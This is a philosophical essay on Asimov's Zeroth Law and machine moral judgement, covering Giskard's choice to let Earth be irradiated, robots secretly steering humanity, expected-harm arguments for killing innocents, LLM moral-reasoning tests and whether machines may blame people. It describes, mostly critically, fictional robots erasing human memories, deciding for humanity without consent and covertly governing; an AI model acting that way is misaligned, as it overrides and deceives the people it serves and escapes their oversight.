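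Kelden Amadiro, a powerful politician on the Spacer planet Aurora, is plotting to destroy Earth. His associate Levular Mandamus has devices that will make the planet's crust too radioactive for anyone to live there. Mandamus wants this to take 150 to 200 years, so that people have time to leave and nobody suspects the Spacers. Amadiro can't bear to leave the destruction to anyone else and demands that it happen about ten times faster. He is threatening Mandamus with a blaster when the two robots arrive.

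Giskard knocks Amadiro out and erases his memory of what happened. Mandamus then argues that the slow version would do good. He says the Spacers would stop feeling threatened by Earth, and the Settlers, who have left Earth to colonise other planets, would get over a reverence for it that holds them back. Mandamus privately expects the Settlers to split up and grow weaker. Giskard thinks the argument is probably right, even though Mandamus doesn't believe it. He lets Mandamus start the devices and then erases his memory as well. But Giskard can't be certain he has chosen correctly, and the conflict destroys his brain. Before he dies, he gives Daneel his powers.

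Giskard removes whatever makes each person dangerous, such as Vasilia's knowledge of his powers and Amadiro's hurry. His treatment of the men would be bizarre if he were judging what they deserved. He lets Mandamus carry out his plan to make a planet uninhabitable, and neither Mandamus nor Amadiro can confess or feel remorse, because neither remembers what he did. The people of Earth are neither guilty nor dangerous, but they lose far more than any of the plotters. Giskard allows this harm because he expects other people, most of them not yet born, to be better off.

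Calvin predicted that a robot might go mad if it had to kill the madman outside the burning house, but it would at least know that it had saved the people inside. Giskard has no such assurance. His breakdown, which may look like a design flaw, also works as a safeguard, because a robot that cannot survive this much doubt can make such a decision only once. Daneel tolerates doubt better and steers human history for thousands of years.

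### Whether anyone can point to humanity

As soon as Daneel states the law, Vasilia objects that humanity is only an abstraction. A robot can point to a particular person, see whether he is injured and understand the injury. She asks whether Daneel can do any of this with humanity.

Daneel's reply later in the novel relies on telepathy. He argues that a telepath can detect the hum of mental activity from Earth's whole population, so one can imagine a similar hum from all the people in the Galaxy, which would make humanity something you could point to.

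At most, this answers the part of the objection about pointing. A doctor listening to a heart has to know what a healthy one sounds like, and it is unclear what a healthy humanity would sound like. If everyone on Earth had to move to other planets over 150 years, the hum might be as loud at the end as at the beginning. It might also be steady in a town where Williamson's humanoids had operated on everyone who was unhappy. Clarke is unimpressed by Daneel's reply and suggests that robots that learn to reason about abstractions may become good at sophistry.

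Clarke also points out that the novel uses "humanity" to mean either all individual people or a separate thing with its own interests, as when people talk about "the State". The Zeroth Law has a problem with either meaning.

If humanity is just the set of all people, then harming it means harming a lot of people. According to Clarke, Asimov added the Zeroth Law because a robot that followed the First Law strictly would protect one person even if this put the survival of the species at risk. But many of Asimov's robots had already abandoned the strict reading and compared how many people would be harmed. Even without a law about humanity, such a robot could stop a man from releasing a deadly virus, because billions of individuals would otherwise die.

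The Zeroth Law adds something only if humanity can come to harm in a way that isn't just harm to many people. Suppose everyone freely decided not to have children, and the species ended in comfort a century later. Some philosophers would call this a terrible loss, and others would say it wronged nobody. A robot would have to settle that question to know whether the Zeroth Law required it to interfere. Vasilia's objection is therefore strongest in the cases where the law would make a difference.

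One of the robots in the novel has similar doubts and tells Daneel that the Zeroth Law deals with "vague groups and probabilities", when it is hard enough to decide quickly which of two individuals will suffer more. When a robot must choose between an individual and humanity, without being sure which aspect of humanity is at stake, he begins to doubt that the Laws are valid at all.

Daneel eventually concedes much of this. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set many thousands of years later, a traveller named Golan Trevize finds him on the Moon of a now radioactive Earth. Trevize asks how he decides what injures humanity as a whole. Daneel answers that the Zeroth Law was the solution in theory, but "in practice, we could never decide". Like Vasilia, he argues that one can estimate an injury to a person, but humanity is an abstraction.

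Daneel encouraged the development of psychohistory, a fictional science that predicts the behaviour of very large populations, and helped to create Gaia, a planet with a collective mind. Psychohistory could help him predict what would happen to humanity if he did nothing, but not judge whether it would count as harm. Gaia is a more promising answer to Vasilia, since a collective mind could presumably tell a robot when something hurt it. But merging people into one mind so that a robot can tell when they are injured would change humanity to suit the rule. It would also be an enormous decision about what is good for humanity, made by a robot that admits it could never decide such things.

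### One life against eight billion

Even if Daneel could define harm to humanity, he would still have to estimate it. Under the expected-harm rule, a tiny estimated probability of harm matters a great deal when the group at risk is large enough.

Suppose a robot calculates that killing a particular chemist would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that is worth 8,000 expected lives:

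8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

The chemist is one person, so the robot should kill him. It need not think he has done anything wrong. He may be working on a harmless fertiliser that somebody else could conceivably turn into a weapon.

The calculation depends on a number that the robot has very little chance of getting right:

| Real effect of killing the chemist on humanity's chance of survival | Expected lives saved | Net result, counting the chemist |
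|---|---|---|
| Raises it by one in a million | 8,000 | 7,999 saved |
| None | 0 | 1 lost |
| Lowers it by one in a million | −8,000 | 8,001 lost |

If the estimate is too high by one in a million, the robot has killed a man for nothing. If it is too high by two in a million, the robot has done the equivalent of killing 8,001 people. This could easily happen, for example if the chemist would have invented a treatment for some future plague. Under this rule, any benefit greater than one in 8 billion justifies killing him.

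Estimates this small can sometimes be checked. If a vaccine protects each of 8 billion people from a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, it will prevent about 8,000 deaths, and statisticians can count deaths before and after. But if the risk is that everyone dies together, removing it will almost certainly change nothing visible. If humanity has a 10% chance of dying out this century, a researcher would have to observe hundreds of billions of separate humanities to detect a change of one in a million in that figure.

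A designer could tell the robot to ignore any probability too small to check. That would protect the chemist, but small risks add up. If 10,000 laboratories each add a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, together they add about 1%, which is worth worrying about.

The limit in *The Evitable Conflict* offers a better solution. A robot that may do only minimal harm could respond to a one-in-a-million risk by asking for a safety inspection, and the chemist would lose only an afternoon if the robot were wrong. The limit would have to be less strict when the evidence is overwhelming, to let the robot use force against the man with the deadly virus. But in that case the robot could show other people the virus, the dispersal equipment and the man's plans. It seems reasonable that the more harm an action would do, the better the robot's evidence must be, and that the robot may never kill based on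 an estimate nobody else could check. This rule abandons the idea that the robot should always do whatever has the best expected result.

Long-run effects raise a deeper worry, which philosophers call cluelessness. Suppose a robot pulls a drowning girl out of a pond. In 500 years she may have thousands of descendants who would not otherwise have existed. One of them might start a war or prevent one. These distant effects could easily outweigh the one life saved, and nobody can say whether they will be good or bad. If the robot has to act for the good of humanity over all time, it seems to have no idea whether it should rescue her.

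A natural reply is that the robot has no more reason to expect a tyrant among the drowning child's descendants than a peacemaker. The unknown effects then cancel out in its estimate, leaving only the fact that a child is drowning. This reply seems right, and it means that the worry about unknown effects gives the robot no reason to avoid ordinary rescues.

It doesn't help Giskard much, though. He has specific reasons to think that losing Earth will help the Settlers and specific reasons to think that it will break them up, and no good way to weigh them against each other. He has no grounds for thinking them equally strong, so he can't treat them as cancelling out. If he did, he would be left with the certain and immediate part of the outcome, which is that people lose their planet, and he should then have stopped the devices.

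### Deciding for people without asking

Clarke argues that the Zeroth Law makes robots more likely to take a superior, paternalistic attitude towards people. In the novel, the robots take on protecting humanity because they judge themselves better able to do it than anyone else. They later conclude that it isn't enough to choose among human beings and that they "must be able to shape" them. Clarke thinks robots could take over in this way without using force, leaving people comfortable and stagnant.

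The charge of paternalism fits some of the robots' actions better than others. The Machines hide their plans from the public so that people won't be unhappy, which is plainly paternalistic. Ruining Vrasayana is not, because nobody claims it is good for him. Giskard's decision about Earth is less clear. If humanity is a single thing, he has overridden its wishes for its own good, but if it is a set of people, he has sacrificed some of them for others.

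In either case, Giskard could have asked them. A care robot can warn an old woman about walking on ice and then let her decide. Giskard could have disabled the devices, told people on Earth what the Spacers had planned, and explained the argument that Earth was holding the Settlers back. He could have told Sophia Quintana, Earth's Undersecretary of Energy, who, according to Fandom, had just helped the robots work out where the devices were.

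People attached to their planet may have refused to leave, and humanity may have suffered for it, but that is a reason for persuading them. Emergencies sometimes leave no time for persuasion, as when someone is about to release a virus, but Giskard faced no such emergency once he had dealt with Amadiro. The plan he approved would take at least 150 years to work. The delay made the plan more humane, but it also gave people time to argue about it for decades and still change their minds, so Giskard could not claim lack of time, the best excuse for not consulting them.

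### Robots that reject the law

After Asimov's death, Gregory Benford, Greg Bear and David Brin wrote three authorised sequels to his *Foundation* novels, in which the robots disagree about the Zeroth Law. Daneel and his allies secretly manage the Galactic Empire. Other robots deny that the Zeroth Law exists and keep to the original three laws, which they associate with Susan Calvin.

These traditional robots also disagree with each other. Some stress the ban on injuring people and conclude that robots should stay out of human politics, because they might hurt someone without realising it if they interfered. Others stress the inaction clause and argue that, since wars and disasters constantly harm people, robots should openly set up a dictatorship to protect them.

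The would-be dictators justify governing the human race by the First Law alone, taking a broad view of the harm that a robot must prevent, so blaming the Zeroth Law for everything is a mistake. Secret rule might be even worse than their proposal, since people living under an open dictatorship at least know who is responsible.

Another group in these novels thinks Daneel's law is too narrow. They propose a higher law protecting all sentient beings, because Daneel has been willing to sacrifice robots and alien life to benefit humanity. Their complaint is fair, but the change would make his practical problem worse. He could never decide what harms humanity, and the new law would also require him to judge harm to every other sentient species, including any whose interests conflict.

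Roger MacBride Allen takes the opposite approach in a trilogy that begins with *Isaac Asimov's Caliban* (1993). Its New Law robots follow four rules:

- They may not injure a human being, but they have no duty to prevent harm.
- They must cooperate with people instead of obeying them.
- They must protect themselves, and nobody can order them to give up their lives.
- They may otherwise do whatever they like.

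The character who designs these rules wants robots to be humanity's partners instead of its slaves. Her rules would remove the usual excuse for robot government, since a robot with no duty to protect people can't claim that the Laws compel it to rule them. Under her rules, the Machines would have had no duty to preserve themselves for humanity's sake, so the Laws would have given them no reason to ruin Vrasayana.

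As in *Little Lost Robot*, the drawback is that a robot may let someone drown. Allen's robots can still rescue people if they want to, and no doubt many would.

But if rescue is optional, the robot can choose whom to rescue. It could pull a kind neighbour out of the river and leave a cruel one there because he deserves to drown, without breaking any of the four rules. The original First Law would have required it to try to save both. The inaction clause can lead to too much interference, but it also stops a robot from choosing whom to help based on what it thinks of them. A better repair would keep a duty to rescue anyone from dangers that are close, serious and fairly certain.

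### Whether desert still matters

Lanning's ban on judging who deserves death still stands under the Zeroth Law. Nothing in the law's wording makes a murderer count for less than a nurse, since each is one person out of 8 billion, and neither the Machines nor Giskard considers what anyone deserves. But the law gives robots the power to decide who must suffer for the sake of the rest, and once harm no longer has to be minimal, it may let them decide who must die. The ban becomes irrelevant, because a robot can kill people for humanity's benefit without judging that they deserve it.

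A robot might still have to judge desert, depending on how harm is defined. Someone might hold that leaving murderers unpunished makes humanity morally worse off, and so harms it, even if nobody gets hurt as a result. A robot that accepted this would have to work out who deserved punishment and how much. The designer could prevent this by defining harm to humanity as death and injury to people, but then the Zeroth Law would add little to a First Law that already compares how many people would be harmed.

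The version of the Zeroth Law that Asimov's robots follow is most dangerous to innocent people. A virologist who has done nothing wrong may have notes that might one day help somebody build a weapon. A robot acting under the Zeroth Law might kill her even while agreeing that she did not deserve it, whereas a robot that punished only the guilty would leave her alone.

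## Whether a machine can judge morally, and whether it may blame

A robot would have to recognise that the virologist has done nothing wrong before it could spare her for that reason. It would need the same ability to tell an arrest from a kidnapping, or to restrain only people who had already started an attack. Some philosophers argue that no machine could have this ability. Others think a machine could have it, at least in limited situations, and researchers have begun to test language models (AI systems that write text) for it.

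A machine that always judged correctly might still have no right to blame anyone. This right is called *standing to blame*, and a critic can lack it even when the criticism is true. If a man who has cheated on his taxes for years tells his neighbour that cheating is wrong, he is correct, but the neighbour can fairly tell him to look at his own tax returns first. A machine might lack standing too, though for different reasons.

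### Four kinds of ethical agent

People who argue about whether a machine can be ethical often mean different things by the word. The American philosopher James Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent, following a classification he had published the year before:

| Kind of agent | What makes it ethical | Example |
|---|---|---|
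| Ethical impact agent | Its actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended this | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built safety or security into it | A cash machine that checks the balance and limits withdrawals |
| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies ethical information in varied situations, works out what to do and resolves conflicts between principles | Asimov's robots |
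| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements about a wide range of situations, can often justify them, and has features such as consciousness and free will | A normal adult human |

Moor describes explicit agents as acting *from* ethics, not merely according to it. A cash machine that pays out the right amount does what an honest bank clerk would do, but it cannot consider how to respond to a customer withdrawing money at gunpoint. An explicit agent could at least try to work out what to do.

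Moor classes Asimov's robots as explicit agents because they consult ethical guidelines before they act. The label fits Byerley, who kept weak cases out of court, and the Georges, who reasoned their way to a terrible conclusion. It fits Speedy less well, because when the Second and Third Laws balanced each other, Speedy ran in circles instead of working out the conflict. Moor accepts that the difference between implicit and explicit agents can be a matter of degree, and Asimov's robots probably fall at different points on that scale.

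The ability an explicit agent uses to decide what it should do also gives it much of what it needs to judge other people. A robot that can work out that it shouldn't take a bicycle from the neighbour's garden can apply the same rule to its owner. To make a desert judgement as well, it would have to find out whether the owner knew whose bicycle it was and whether anybody had forced him to take it.

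Moor doesn't think a machine has to be a full agent to act ethically. He answers the objection that robots lack consciousness by pointing out that a chess program lacks it too and still plays chess. He answers the objection that they lack free will by saying that people seem to need it to overcome a weak nature, which a robot need not have. The free will objection is even weaker when the machine is judging someone else. To decide whether a man signed a contract under threat, the machine needs evidence about his freedom, and its own is irrelevant.

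Moor's comparison with chess is weaker than he wants, because the rules of chess settle who has won and nothing similar settles whether someone was right to break a promise. Moor recognises that ethics has fuzzier standards, which is why he would test a robot mainly by the justifications it offers. He thought the most serious objection was probably that computers lacked common sense. That objection is weaker than it was in 2007, now that general-purpose models can usually tell from a written description what injury someone is at risk of.

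### Anderson's case against the Three Laws

A machine that applies principles well will still act badly if the principles are bad. In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argues that the Three Laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics whether or not robots have *moral standing*, meaning that their interests matter morally. Moral standing is different from standing to blame.

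If robots have moral standing, then the Laws make slaves of beings with rights. Anderson reviews the tests philosophers have proposed for moral standing, including the ability to suffer, self-consciousness and the ability to want the thing one claims a right to. She finds that Andrew, the robot in *The Bicentennial Man*, passes most or all of them, although she admits this would be hard to establish for a real robot.

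In case robots have no moral standing, Anderson also uses an argument from Immanuel Kant, who thought that people could use animals for human purposes but that cruelty to animals makes people hard towards each other. In Asimov's story, bullies order the robot Andrew to undress and take himself apart. The Second Law makes him obey, and the First Law stops him from defending himself. When a man arrives to help, the bullies insult him too. Anderson concludes that Laws which let people treat a humanlike machine this way are likely to lead people to harm each other.

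The scene is weak evidence for that, since men like these would probably have insulted the rescuer anyway. And if Kant is right, the fault lies mostly in unlimited obedience. A Second Law that let robots refuse pointless orders to destroy themselves would fix much of the problem without weakening the duty to protect people. But Andrew's predicament does show how little a robot's moral judgement affects what the Laws require. Even if he concluded that the bullies were behaving disgracefully, he would still have to obey their order to dismantle himself.

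Anderson is more hopeful about machines with better principles. She thinks they could be more consistent than people, who abandon their principles when their emotions carry them away. She favours the approach of W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who held that we have several duties and that the stronger duty overrides the weaker when they conflict. This approach has no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger, but Anderson suggests that a machine could learn one by generalising from correct answers in particular cases. The ability to judge a dilemma nobody had shown it before would be one sign that a machine was reasoning about ethics for itself.

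### Whether anyone can write the rules down

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, three philosophers, doubt that any computer could get that far. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they raise two objections to autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that choose their own targets. A blog post on the paper, *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), sets out one of them like this:

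1. For an autonomous weapon to exercise moral judgement, moral judgement must be codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

Support for the second premise comes largely from philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that however subtle a moral code is, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Suppose a designer tries to write down when a surgeon may operate, and starts by requiring the patient's consent. An unconscious patient can't consent, so the designer adds an exception for emergencies. Then a man arrives unconscious with a card in his wallet refusing surgery, and the designer has to qualify the exception. But the card is twelve years old, and his wife says he has changed his mind. On McDowell's view, the designer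 will never finish, whereas a sensible doctor can see what matters in each case without a complete list of rules.

The first premise is flawed. As the blog post points out, a programmer can have a machine infer principles from a large number of sample cases. Such a machine still follows instructions for learning from examples, but nobody has to know the moral principles in advance. The argument seems to work only if we confuse computer code with a code of ethics. Moor adds that if people act ethically without an algorithm, they must do it somehow, and he sees no reason why a robot couldn't use a similar procedure.

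Purves and colleagues answer that moral judgement may require consciousness or practical wisdom, and that no programmed computer could have either. The blog post's author replies that claims about what AI can never do tend to be disproved. This one has become harder to defend. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) notes that until recently many people expected moral understanding in machines to require programming in a moral theory, learning values from people's preferences, or some undiscovered equivalent of how humans learn morality. Language models now write detailed moral analyses, although nobody has given them a complete list of principles.

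A robot that learns from cases can be harder to correct, though. If a robot with written rules stops the wrong man, an engineer can look for the faulty rule, and Dennis and colleagues could even prove what their robot would do. But a robot that wrongly treats a surgeon as an attacker after learning from 10,000 examples may have no faulty rule to find, so its makers can only give it more cases and see whether it improves.

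### Acting for the right reasons

The other objection that Purves and colleagues raise would apply even to a machine whose decisions were as good as a human's. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who decides whether a person lives or dies should do so for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent has to take something to be a reason, which requires a belief or some similar attitude.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
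4. Therefore, there is always something wrong with letting a machine decide who lives or dies, even if it decides correctly.

They compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules of war but cannot appreciate the moral reasons for them. He may never shoot a civilian, but most of us would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited many such men.

The obvious reply is that the people a soldier might have shot would care more about the result than about his reasons. The blog post describes a hypothetical soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene. An autonomous weapon that cannot use moral reasons picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, the soldier makes 15 more such mistakes, and it would be hard to explain to those victims' families why his better reasons were worth it.

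Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, also starts from the fact that real soldiers do not necessarily act ideally, and argues that deploying some autonomous weapons would be morally preferable. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, calls the argument made by Purves and colleagues unsound, and takes its conclusion to be that deploying these weapons is impermissible. But Purves and colleagues say that they aren't arguing for an absolute prohibition, and that a significant reduction in mistakes could outweigh their objection. They even accept the awkward consequence that a landmine able to recognise and spare civilians would be open to the objection, because it would choose whom to kill, while an ordinary mine that blew up anybody would not. They reply that sparing civilians is a moral improvement that has to be weighed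 against the objection. That seems right, but it suggests that the objection doesn't carry much weight when lives are at stake.

A machine's reasons matter more when it judges someone than when it rescues someone. A drowning man has no complaint if the lifeguard saves him only for the wages, but a defendant convicted by a coin toss does, even if he is guilty, because the verdict had nothing to do with what he did. A machine's verdict could depend on the right facts without the machine caring about them. If it would have cleared the defendant had the fingerprints not matched, then it convicted him because of the fingerprints, in the sense that he is entitled to demand. He might prefer a judge who also felt the seriousness of sending a man to prison, but it is less clear that he has a right to one.

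### Adam's app

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that people who want to build moral machines have misunderstood ethics. He imagines Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, he will most likely die, and his organs could save three other people. Adam can't decide, so he asks an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with professional ethicists. He does what it suggests and sleeps easily that night.

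Most people will feel that Adam has behaved badly. Yet nobody would object if he used an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, or let a mechanic diagnose a fault in his car. Sparrow, who draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, explains the difference by an argument with roughly these steps:

1. An ethical decision belongs to a particular person, who remains responsible for it whatever advice he takes, and any remorse will be his.
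2. The weight of a moral opinion depends partly on whether the person who gives it has the life and character to stand behind it.
3. Machines have no such lives, and they lack the faces and bodies that let us tell real remorse from a pretence.
4. Therefore, a machine cannot make ethical decisions of its own, and its advice has no more authority than a book's.

Gogoshin, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, changes the example in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (2023). Her Adam is desperate, running out of time and about to toss a coin. He has an AI named Hal, which has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices. Hal knows Adam better than anyone else does, just as Adam knew Zack, so Adam asks Hal what someone with his values would do. He accepts that he is still responsible for the decision. Gogoshin expects us not to criticise him this time, and I think most readers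 would agree.

So the first Adam went wrong because he stopped thinking, and he could have done that with a human adviser. But Hal's success doesn't prove that it can judge morally. It predicts Adam's values, and if Adam were callous, an equally accurate Hal would give callous advice.

Sparrow's argument also leaves more room for machine judgement than his title suggests. He insists that ethical questions are objective, in the sense that Adam can't make his decision right just by approving of it. If so, a machine could give the right answer, even if its answer carried no authority. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, notes that critics such as Sparrow don't always make clear whether they mean only that machines cannot be full moral agents, or also that machines cannot be what Graff calls "functionally moral systems", which are more limited.

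The argument is weakest for judgements about other people. Adam's dilemma is personal because it concerns his father and his own choice. Whether a stranger stole a bicycle is not personal to a juror or to a robot that saw him. The robot can notice that the man cut through a lock and ran without having a life history of its own, and anyone with the same evidence should reach the same verdict.

### What the tests measure

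Moor proposed evaluating a robot's judgement by comparing its decisions with human ones or by assessing its justifications. Researchers can now do both with language models, and the two methods give different impressions of how well the models judge.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) used 500 items from five areas of moral judgement, adapted from the ETHICS collection. Human annotators and a range of models labelled each item and gave grounds for their labels. The models' labels often agreed closely with the human majority's, but the models' grounds differed systematically from the humans' even when the labels matched. Models gave more or less attention than humans did to considerations such as harm, respect, promise-keeping, justice, desert and whether an excuse was relevant.

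Suppose a man promises to watch his daughter's school play but misses it because he stopped to help at a car crash. People might say that he did nothing wrong because he had a good excuse. A machine might reach the same verdict because his daughter wasn't upset. Now suppose he missed the play because he was in the pub, and his daughter still didn't mind. People will probably say that he broke his promise without an excuse, but a machine that considers only harm will clear him again. Such a machine judges harm in both cases and labels the result a judgement of wrongness.

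The disagreements over what people deserve and what excuses them are a particular problem for a robot that has to judge people. The robot can often tell from what happened that an act was wrong, but it can't tell whether someone deserves blame without knowing which excuses count.

Even perfect agreement with people, on both labels and reasons, would not show that a machine was right. Suppose we knew the correct answers to 100 yes-or-no moral questions, and the human majority got 90 of them right. A machine that agreed with the majority on 90 questions could have all 100 right, if it disagreed only where the majority was wrong, or only 80, if it repeated all ten of the majority's mistakes and added ten of its own. Sparrow cites the history of slavery to show that a majority can be wrong about ethics.

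Researchers have no answer key for ethics, so some assess a model's reasoning instead of its verdicts. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, reviews earlier tests of moral competence and identifies three significant shortcomings. Their own method, according to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), scores how well a model identifies, weighs and combines the morally relevant features of a case, with ethicists as the benchmark.

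*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* disputes recent claims that LLMs reason badly about morality. The people who wrote the marking guides for tests of moral reasoning had missed some reasonable points that models made, so the models lost marks unfairly. When frontier models wrote their own guides, these covered 83–89% of the considerations in the human ones.

That is impressive, but a list of considerations is not yet a judgement. A model might find 18 of the 20 considerations in a medical case and miss that the patient had refused the operation, or it might list the refusal but give it hardly any weight. In a written test case, most of the relevant facts have already been selected, whereas a robot in a hospital corridor would have to notice them.

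A model's stated reasons may also have little to do with its choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models using a scale of moral reasoning in which the lowest stages concern self-interest and the highest, 5 and 6, appeal to general principles. All 13 gave mostly stage 5 and 6 answers, which was very different from the human pattern, and some gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. All the models also reasoned in nearly the same way from one dilemma to the next. Anderson counted consistency as one of a machine's strengths, but she meant that it would apply its principles without making exceptions for its own convenience. Giving the same style of answer to every problem is a different kind of consistency, and it may mean that the model hasn't responded to what is distinctive about each case.

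Several researchers therefore separate moral *performance*, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral *competence*, which is giving them for morally appropriate reasons. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argued that current tests don't establish competence. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May works, reports that they think it is important to establish competence before anyone relies on a model to allocate organs for transplant. They argue that if a model has given acceptable answers to 1,000 cases without understanding why they were acceptable, we have less reason to expect an acceptable answer to the next unusual case.

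*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* points out a difficulty with tests that use people as the standard: people with different values will disagree about what the standard should be. It proposes measuring competence by structural conditions instead, before anyone decides which values the machine should have. That could reveal a model that contradicts itself, but structure can't be enough, because a robot that consistently applied a cruel code would be predictable and we would still not want it to judge anyone.

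*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the answer also depends on how much we demand. If moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models don't have it. But a robot that has to distinguish an arrest from a kidnapping needs much less. It has to notice the uniform, the warrant and the officer's behaviour, and change its verdict if the uniform turns out to be a costume. The evidence suggests that models can often notice such details in written cases. It is still uncertain whether their verdicts reliably depend on the right facts, especially when they judge what someone deserves.

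### How critics lose the right to blame

Moor distinguishes whether a robot is competent to make a decision from whether anyone should let it. A robot might be competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal, but she would probably still want to choose for herself. Similarly, a critic can know exactly what someone did wrong and still have no right to blame him, usually because the critic is a hypocrite, helped cause the wrong, or is meddling.

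The tax cheat is a hypocrite because he holds his neighbour to a rule he excuses himself from. Suppose a delivery robot that regularly drives on the pavement tells off a cyclist for riding there. Whether it is a hypocrite depends on what it does when the cyclist points this out. If it reports its own offence and moves onto the road, it has applied the rule to itself. If it makes excuses for robots but not for cyclists, it has a hypocrite's double standard, even if it has no feelings. The models that justified low-minded choices in lofty terms would be open to the same complaint if they criticised people for choosing the same way.

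A robot that never breaks a rule is not a hypocrite for blaming someone who does, but its criticism may sound unearned. It can't get drunk, so it resists no temptation by staying sober. It still seems to have the standing to blame a drunk driver, since a lifelong teetotaller who dislikes the taste of alcohol may do so. But it has less insight into how hard it would have been for the driver to refuse the last drink, and that difficulty may affect how much blame he deserves.

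Complicity works differently for a machine, because the people behind it may be the ones who are complicit. Suppose a betting app sends a man special offers every evening and, when he has lost his rent money, tells him that he has let his children down. That may be true, but he could fairly answer that the app is in no position to say so. Even if an app can't be responsible for anything, and so can't be complicit, the company that designed the offers can be. The company also wrote the app or chose the model that produces its messages, so it shouldn't be able to avoid the man's objection by having software scold him.

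The last ground, that the matter is none of the critic's business, depends largely on roles. A cleaning robot that finds a hotel receipt may correctly infer that a husband is having an affair, but this is no more its business than it would be a human cleaner's. A robot that supervises an exam may object when a student copies from his neighbour, because its job is to prevent cheating. But some wrongs are everybody's business, and any passer-by may condemn a man for beating a child. Whether a passing robot may do so too depends on whether "everybody" includes robots. None of the usual grounds for losing standing settles that, because they apply only to a critic who had standing to begin with.

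### A critic that nobody can blame

There is a simple argument that machines never had the right to blame people. Blame is partly a demand. When a woman blames her brother for selling their mother's ring, she expects him to explain himself, apologise or make up for it. He can make the same demand of her if she does something similar. A machine can make this demand of people but can't be subject to it, so by blaming them it would claim a right over them that they could never have over it.

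Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that machines cannot be full moral agents and can never be held morally responsible for the consequences of their outputs, which supports the premise that machines are not answerable in this way. Sparrow's earlier point about authority also supports it. If a machine can't stand behind its words when it advises Adam, it can't stand behind them when it tells him he ought to be ashamed.

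The difference shows when the critic makes a mistake. Suppose a security guard publicly accuses a woman of stealing a scarf that she was wearing when she came in. He owes her an apology, and he may be embarrassed or lose his job. A robot that makes the same accusation can apologise, as Speedy did at length on Mercury, but it loses nothing by doing so. Moor responds to worries about responsibility by saying that we could treat a faulty robot as the cause of what went wrong and repair it. This helps the next customer but doesn't give the woman anyone who has to answer for what happened to her.

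One could argue, however, that a machine might become answerable enough. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes about whom to attack, so useful ones must be able to interpret human expressions of blame and respond to them properly. Such a robot could listen to the woman, accept that it had been wrong and stop making the same mistake. It would not feel guilt, but Gogoshin doubts that remorse is essential. She suggests that a machine might be able to detect what matters morally, and be moved by it, without being able to feel or express remorse. She also thinks that machines may be better than people at following their own advice, which would protect them from charges of hypocrisy.

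This reply has some force, because we don't always require a critic to be fully answerable. A four-year-old whose father breaks a promice can tell him that he shouldn't have, and he owes her an answer, even though nobody would hold her to her own promises in the same way. But she is the person he wronged, and people who have been wronged have the clearest standing to blame. Most machines lack this standing, because nothing anyone does to a cleaning robot wrongs it. Andrew might be an exception. If Anderson is right that Andrew has rights, then the bullies wronged him, and he could blame them on his own behalf. Whether a machine can blame as a victim may therefore depend on whether it has moral standing.

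Gogoshin also answers Sparrow's claim that a moral message means little without a person behind it. She says she might read an important one on a tea towel and take it seriously without knowing anything about who put it there. That is a good point about advice, but blame also requires a right to an explanation from the person blamed. If a tea towel makes a man realise that he has been unkind to his wife, he owes her an apology but owes the tea towel nothing. A robot's comment could help him in the same way, by being true and well timed, without the robot having any right to an explanation.

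The best case for letting machines blame people is probably that they can do it on behalf of someone else. When a speed camera leads to a fine, the driver doesn't question the camera's right to judge, because the authority that installed it stands behind the penalty and has to answer for a wrong reading. In the same way, a school could have a robot tell pupils that copying is against the rules and that the school takes it seriously. Sparrow himself holds that the designers or users of a machine become responsible for what it does in situations they could not foresee. If they accept that responsibility, the machine can rely on their standing to blame.

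People can lend a machine only the standing they have themselves. The betting company has no standing to scold its customers, so its app has none either. A person who lends standing must also know roughly what they are endorsing. A head teacher can endorse a fixed warning about copying. But if the robot improvises and tells a boy that he is a disgrace to his family, she may never have wanted anyone to say that, and her having approved the robot's purchase doesn't make the remark acceptable.

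### Preventing harm without blaming anyone

A person can lose the right to blame someone and still have the right to stop him. Suppose a man who stabbed someone last year sees a stranger about to do the same. If he calls the stranger a terrible person, the stranger can reply that the man is no better. But if he grabs the stranger's wrist, "You did it too" is no reason for him to let go, because the intended victim has a claim to protection that doesn't depend on the rescuer's record.

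A robot may have no standing to blame an attacker, because nobody could blame it in return, but it can still be right to take his knife. If it must first judge that the attack is wrongful, it needs the ability to make that judgement but not the right to express it as blame. It can use its conclusion about the man to decide whom to hold back, without saying anything about his character.

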